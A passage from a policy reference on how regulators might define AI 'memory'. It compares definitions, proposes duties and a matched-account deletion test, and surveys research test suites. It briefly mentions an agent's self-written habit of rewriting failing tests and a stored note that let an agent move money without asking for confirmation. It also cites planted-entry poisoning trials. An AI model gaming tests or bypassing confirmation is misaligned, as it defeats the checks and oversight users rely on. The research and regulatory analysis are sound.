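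The note "When a test fails, update the test" isn't about a person either. "Does not want to be asked for confirmation" comes closer because it records a preference, and a user could have it deleted if it is linked to their account. But the note is roughly what the user said, which did no harm in that session, and few people would think to look for it before the agent moved their money.

Privacy measures don't remove the procedures an agent writes in its own notes. An agent that strips names from its store keeps these procedures, and a search for health data would miss them. A filter for hostile content would also miss them, because no attacker wrote them.

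## Which definitions could a regulator apply?

Data protection law covers a note about Ana's epilepsy but not an agent's note to itself, "When a test fails, update the test". Either can change what a system does next week. A regulator who wants rules for both has to settle what counts as memory, and there are four main ways to define it. These are simplified wordings of each:

- By product feature: any feature that a company offers for remembering past conversations
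- By storage technique: any collection outside the model that software searches for text to add to the model's input
- By time or session: any use, in an answer, of information that the user gave in a previous session or more than twelve hours ago
- By function: any information from or about earlier interactions that the system can use to affect a later output

### Ten cases

The table shows whether each wording counts a case as memory.

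| Case | Product feature | Storage technique | Time or session | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public manual | No | Yes | No | No |
| Searched email | Not if sold as an email connection | Yes | Only what Ana told the assistant earlier | Only mail that came out of earlier sessions |
| Saved note | Yes | Only if software searches for it | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Yes | Not if software inserts it whole | Yes | Yes |
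| Inferred profile | Only if the company presents it as memory | Only if software searches it | Unclear, since Ana never said it | Yes, if it draws on her sessions |
| Audit log | No | No | No | No |
| Log fed back | Only if offered as a feature | Yes for old passages, no for a risk score | Yes | Yes |
| Trained weights | No | No | Unclear | Unclear if everyone shares them, yes if trained for one user |
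| Prompt cache | No | No | No | No |
| Month-long chat | No | Not while the whole chat fits in the input | Yes, after twelve hours | Depends on what "earlier" means |

The product-feature definition is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to read the settings page. But it lets the company decide what counts as memory. Anthropic's search over past chats is separate from the feature it calls memory, though either could bring up Ana's epilepsy. American bills already differ widely in which products they cover. In *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum identified eleven legislative frameworks for defining chatbots. Feature names are still useful for a narrower rule requiring a switch labelled "memory off" to do what users would expect.

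The wording based on storage technique wrongly counts the public manual and can miss the summary. Listing more techniques would help only until engineers chose one not on the list. *Memorix* (2026) describes several routes by which memory reaches an agent that writes software. Some rule files go into the model's input in full before work starts. For "skills", which are stored instructions for particular jobs, the software inserts only names and descriptions, and the agent fetches the rest when it judges a skill relevant. Ordinary files enter when the agent opens them. Searching an outside store by similarity is another route. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the form of a memory separately from its purpose and from how it changes over time.

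A time limit handles the month-long chat best, as New York's twelve-hour rule for minors shows. The definition's weakness is the phrase "that the user gave". If the permit agent picked up the false rule about Northside Clinic from a notice, the definition would miss it, because no user gave the agent that rule.

The functional wording classifies most cases sensibly. California's definition of persistent memory, which refers to using prior conversations in future ones, is close to it. However, "earlier" needs a time limit, and the wording must account for model weights that all users share.

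### A proposed definition

No legislature has adopted the following wording, which is this reference's own proposal:

> Memory is information from or about particular earlier interactions, in any form, that an AI system can use to affect a later output without anyone entering it again.

An "interaction" is a conversation or a task run, including anything the system read during it, so the false notice about the clinic qualifies once the agent saves it. "Earlier" means in a previous session or more than 24 hours before the output. The 24-hour threshold is a judgement that excludes a day's work in one thread but includes a companion chat that resumes every evening for months.

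The word "particular" excludes general instructions that staff rewrite after reading a sample of logs. It also excludes most shared weights, because one chat among millions usually leaves no usable trace. A regulator could still count shared weights as memory when testers get the model to reproduce text from someone's chats. Weights trained for one user already count as memory.

"Can use" covers any record the software is able to use, whether or not it has done so yet. A product has memory if any available setting allows such use, and a record is memory if the software can currently use it. The last phrase of the definition excludes text that Ana pastes into a new chat herself.

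The definition can also be written in the earlier notation. Let *D* be the set of all records that come from one disclosure, and let *S* − *D* be the store without them. The records in *D* are memory if, for at least one possible later input *x* and answer *y*,

P(*y* | *x*, *S*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*, *S* − *D*).

An inspector has to remove the whole set of records at once. If Ana's epilepsy appears in both a saved note and a summary, removing only one may leave every answer unchanged, and an inspector who tested them one by one would then wrongly conclude that neither was memory.

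The privacy version covers only personal memory, which is memory that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. That person need not be the user, so a record of Ben's peanut allergy in Ana's account counts. Almost everything in a consumer assistant's store will qualify.

The safety version has no such condition. It covers the clinic notice, the agent's habit of rewriting failed tests, and rules that many employees' agents share. A note such as "does not want to be asked for confirmation" falls under both versions.

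### Duties for three kinds of record

Applying the same duties to all records would be too strict for a security log and too lax for a guess about someone's health. The duties could instead increase as follows.

| Record | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, but never returned to the model | Audit log | Set a deletion date, restrict access, and keep evidence that no software passes the record back |
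| Can return to the model | Saved note, summary, searchable chat | All of the above; also show the user what the model can receive, record its source, and correct or delete it together with its copies |
| Inference that can return | "May be unfit to drive" | All of the above; also label it as an inference, show what it rests on, and delete it when the company deletes its source |

These duties would not reduce anyone's existing rights, so Ana could still ask for a copy of a log entry about her under the GDPR. A record moves to the second row when its use changes, so a company that wanted to let its assistant search years of old chats would have to provide the controls before it switched the search on. The third row would also require explicit consent for inferences about health and other special categories, as EU law generally does already.

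A rule requiring companies to show people their records should be specific, because companies can technically comply and still leave people uninformed. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that users be able to inspect and edit what an agent has inferred about them, and that regulators limit how many clicks it takes to reach that information. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), only three of fifteen participants found the usual memory controls without help. Twelve found the study's alternative, called Fence, easier to interpret, and they particularly valued being able to predict what it would remember.

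Rules that people set in advance also work in software, though imperfectly. In the HEAMS tests, Goel and colleagues gave a memory system instructions such as not to retain health information. When no program enforced the instructions, the system could recall every prohibited fact. Adding such a program cut recall of those facts to at most 15.6%, but the system also lost about the same share of the facts it was allowed to keep.

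The safety version needs duties that apply to the whole system. A company should test its agent with a full memory store as well as an empty one, be able to restore an earlier version of the store, and check entries both when the software saves them and when it reads them. Goel and colleagues planted misleading entries in 360 trials. Their system resisted 40% of these attacks with no checks, 85% with a check on saving, 82% with a check on reading and 89% with both. Adding the check on reading to the check on saving helps little on average, but it can catch entries that the software saved before anyone knew they were false.

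### A test with matched accounts

An inspector can test the definition from outside by creating accounts that differ in one earlier disclosure.

1. Create three groups of accounts with the same settings, subscription, country and stated age.
2. Send the same everyday messages from all of them. In groups B and C, include Ana's question about epilepsy medicine and a hay fever tablet. In group A, send a neutral question of similar length instead.
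3. In group C, delete the disclosure by following the company's own instructions.
4. Wait until the company's stated deletion period has passed. Then open a new session in every account on the same day and ask for help applying for a job as a delivery driver.
5. Have people who don't know which group an answer came from mark whether it raises health or fitness to drive.

The neutral question comes from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), who in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* paired every test conversation with a copy in which small talk replaced the request to forget. Without such a copy, a system that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it. The script must also fix the user's messages in advance because, according to *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), users tend to confirm what an agent brings up from memory, which puts the fact back into the record.

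Group C has its own accounts because questioning the same account before and after deletion could spoil the result. The first answer might mention epilepsy, and the software might save it. The waiting period also matters because a memory summary can outlast the chat behind it by 30 days, according to OpenAI's help pages, as cited in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026).

Here are some invented results, with 400 accounts in each group.

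| Group | Answers that raise health or fitness to drive | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A: neutral question | 24 | 6% |
| B: epilepsy question kept | 136 | 34% |
| C: epilepsy question deleted | 36 | 9% |

Group A's rate is above zero because an assistant may mention medical requirements to anyone who wants to drive for a living. For two groups of *n* accounts with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

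1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

B and A differ by 28 points, with a margin of error of 5.2. The disclosure clearly affected later answers, so this product has memory. C and A differ by 3 points, with a margin of error of 3.6, so the remaining effect could be anywhere from zero to 6.6 points. Neither the inspector nor the company can conclude from this result whether deletion worked.

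A rule should settle in advance who bears that uncertainty. It could require the company to show that any remaining effect is below, for example, 2 points. With 400 accounts per group, even a company whose deletion worked perfectly would rarely pass. About 1,100 accounts per group would reduce the margin of error to 2 points, but such a company would need about 2,200 per group to pass four times out of five.

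An invented detail makes the deletion test more sensitive. If the disclosure names a clinic that doesn't exist, no account in group A should mention it, and one mention in group C would be strong evidence of a leftover record. The inspector would then also ask directly what the assistant knows about the user's health. With or without an invented detail, the inspector should use dozens of different disclosures, since a product may handle health information well and financial information badly. The inspector should calculate the margin across disclosures because answers about the same fact tend to be wrong together.

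### Test suites that already exist

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) came closest to running this test on real products. The researchers opened accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika for invented people with personal details too unusual for the assistants to guess. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some details, including ones about health and self-harm. The memory shown to users omitted about 20% of what the assistants had stored. When Gemini wrote emails on a user's behalf, it leaked stored details to the recipient in 31.9% of tests.

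The study used only two invented people, so it is good evidence that deletion can fail on all five products but weak evidence of how often it fails for ordinary users. Pasted text containing words such as "remember" also made some assistants store more, so an inspector should include a pasted document among the disclosures.

Other suites test memory software in the laboratory. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 2,400 harmless requests, each with and without a history that contained one sensitive disclosure, and scored unrequested use of the history from 0 to 100. Scores were at most 0.3 without the history, but with it they ranged from 8.9 to 26.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 51.3 to 83.0 for the other three models. The software retrieved the sensitive disclosure itself in less than a third of cases, but related entries and summaries often led the models to bring up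 the subject.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and three models on 135 requests to forget, such as a user asking an assistant in conversation to forget a home address. No combination of system and model fully passed more than two requests. To pass this strict test, a system had to stop revealing the fact, withstand five attempts to extract it, learn a similar new fact and keep unrelated memories intact. Some systems had no way to delete anything and stored the request as another message. Others deleted too much. Goel and colleagues found that the best system they tested erased 47% of the facts users asked it to forget, and none made more than 4% of requested corrections properly.

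These were mostly open-source systems, and the requests came in conversation. A delete button may do better.

| Suite | What it can show an inspector | Access it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGETMENOT, by Jarin and colleagues | Whether a commercial assistant stores, displays and deletes planted facts | Ordinary accounts | Two invented people |
| HUSH-Bench, by Xu and colleagues | Whether sensitive history surfaces unasked | Control over what the model receives | Influence that never shows in the wording |
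| Bemula, by Xie and colleagues | Whether a request to forget works and spares other facts | A system that testers can reset | Copies in caches, logs and outside services |
| HEAMS, by Goel and colleagues | Privacy, user control, resistance to planted entries, and cost | A connection to the memory software | Shared memory, and agents that use many tools |

A regulator would have to check the grading before relying on any of these, because language models grade most of the answers. Xie and colleagues found 98% agreement between their judge model and people on 100 answers, but Goel and colleagues have not compared theirs with human judgements.

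### What the test misses

Suppose the invented clinic comes up in none of 400 accounts after deletion. The true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, which would be 7,500 people in a service with a million users. A test of 400 requests would have a 92% chance of missing memory that affects only one request in 5,000. Complaints can lead inspectors to the unusual requests that random tests miss. New York's new law on unsafe features for minors requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints, according to the text on the State Senate's website.

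A disclosure can also influence answers without changing the words that the markers look for. If the assistant steers Ana towards office jobs but never mentions her health, the count in step 5 stays the same. To detect this kind of influence, an inspector can add a test in which someone reads one answer from group A and one from group B and guesses which account had mentioned epilepsy. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so with 400 pairs, a score of 55% or more would suggest that the disclosure changed the answers.

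A bigger gap is that outside testing can miss records the company holds but the assistant doesn't currently use. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each secret. They then deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. In one configuration, the assistant answered only 17.3% of questions about the secrets using its own search, so an outside tester would have thought it had mostly forgotten them. The same model answered 98.7% when the researchers gave it the remaining related records directly.

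Removing ten more messages, which a model picked from twenty search results, still left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, depending on the system and model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes the same problem, in which the remaining messages refer indirectly to the deleted fact. Zhang and colleagues designed their secrets to be deducible, so ordinary conversations would give much lower percentages. A rule can reasonably require a company to delete the statement and its copies, but not every combination of harmless messages that implies it.

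Only an inspector with access to the company's systems can find unused records. The inspector would need:

- a map of every route by which information from one session can reach another, including summaries, safety scores, caches and training
- the exact input that the model received for each test answer
- a record of which entries the software derived from which message
- the retention period for each component, with evidence of completed deletions
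- a list of the chats that went into each version of the model

Much of this already appears in AEPD's guidance under traceability, which means knowing where data came from, who changed them and when, and for what purpose. AEPD also distinguishes switching storage off from telling the model to ignore what it has stored, and an inspector should find out which of these a company's "off" switch does. Goel and colleagues offer a standard form, the Agent Memory System Card, for describing how a memory system works. Their own system shows why the form matters, because its delete function hides entries from search but keeps them in a raw log. A record deleted this way may pass the outside test but still be stored, and so fall under the first row of the duties table.

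### Would the definition cover too much?

Almost any program that saves something could meet the functional definition. The Business Council objected to the breadth of New York's bill, and this definition is broader than the New York clause. It covers an assistant that recalls a preferred font size. It also covers the files that agents produce as they work, which, as *Memorix* describes, they often read again in later sessions. A letter that Ana's assistant drafts on Monday and consults on Friday would therefore count as memory.

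The definition only sets where duties begin and doesn't ban anything. Ana can already open, edit and delete her letter, so the company has little left to do to comply. A legislature that wanted to ban certain uses of memory, as New York did for minors, would need to add a much narrower clause. Font sizes and similar settings that users choose and can see could be exempt, provided the exemption doesn't cover the reason for the setting.

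### Could companies design around it?

Under this wording, a company gains nothing by storing notes as weights, moving them to Ana's phone or stretching one session over a year, because the effect on later answers stays the same. The company could still try to recognise the inspector's accounts and treat them differently. Commercial assistants already have defences against automated use, which Jarin and colleagues had to work around. An inspector could recruit volunteers to run some of the scripts by hand and compare their results with the company's own.

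A company might also place its memory store in a separate firm. New York's law deals with a version of this by requiring courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably structure themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate enforcement. A memory rule could include a similar clause.

### Can small firms afford it?

The strict version of the deletion test has three groups of 2,200 accounts with two sessions each, for a total of 13,200 sessions. Sessions in Jarin and colleagues' study averaged about 1,600 tokens, so the whole test would use roughly 21 million tokens. A firm can script this on its own product. Some of the laboratory suites are slower. In one part of HEAMS, a system called HippoRAG 2 took about 1,533 seconds per question, so 500 questions run one after another would take almost nine days.

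Tracking which entry came from which message will probably cost small firms more than testing, especially if their software didn't record this from the start. Many use a memory component from another supplier, who could test deletion in it once, so that each firm would check only its own logs and copies. An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, because a companion app with 5,000 users can hold more intimate records than an office tool with millions. A firm whose product keeps nothing between sessions would only need to file a short statement.

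Large developers may soon be able to run such tests as part of a required review. Levy reports that California now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

### Is existing law enough?

Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that there is "no AI exceptionalism" in privacy law, and that established principles become harder to put into practice when systems infer, remember and act. Recent enforcement supports their argument. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had given up plans to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) relies on the GDPR, which does not define memory. Zhang and Zhu likewise argue that existing cookie rules cover memory on a user's device.

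The objection is largely right about the privacy version, at least in Europe, where new rights over "memory" would duplicate those over personal data. The definition would be more useful in guidance, which could specify that deletion requests cover summaries and inferences and explain how a company can show that it has complied. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that address chatbot memory. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reported in September that the Council planned to adopt them in November.

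Data protection law may not be enough to enforce the safety definition, because a false entry or an unsafe habit may not concern an identifiable person, and a data protection authority may then have no power over it. A legislature would have to put rules based on that definition in product safety law or in its rules for high-risk AI. The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, which could help an inspector trace a false entry back to the session that produced it.
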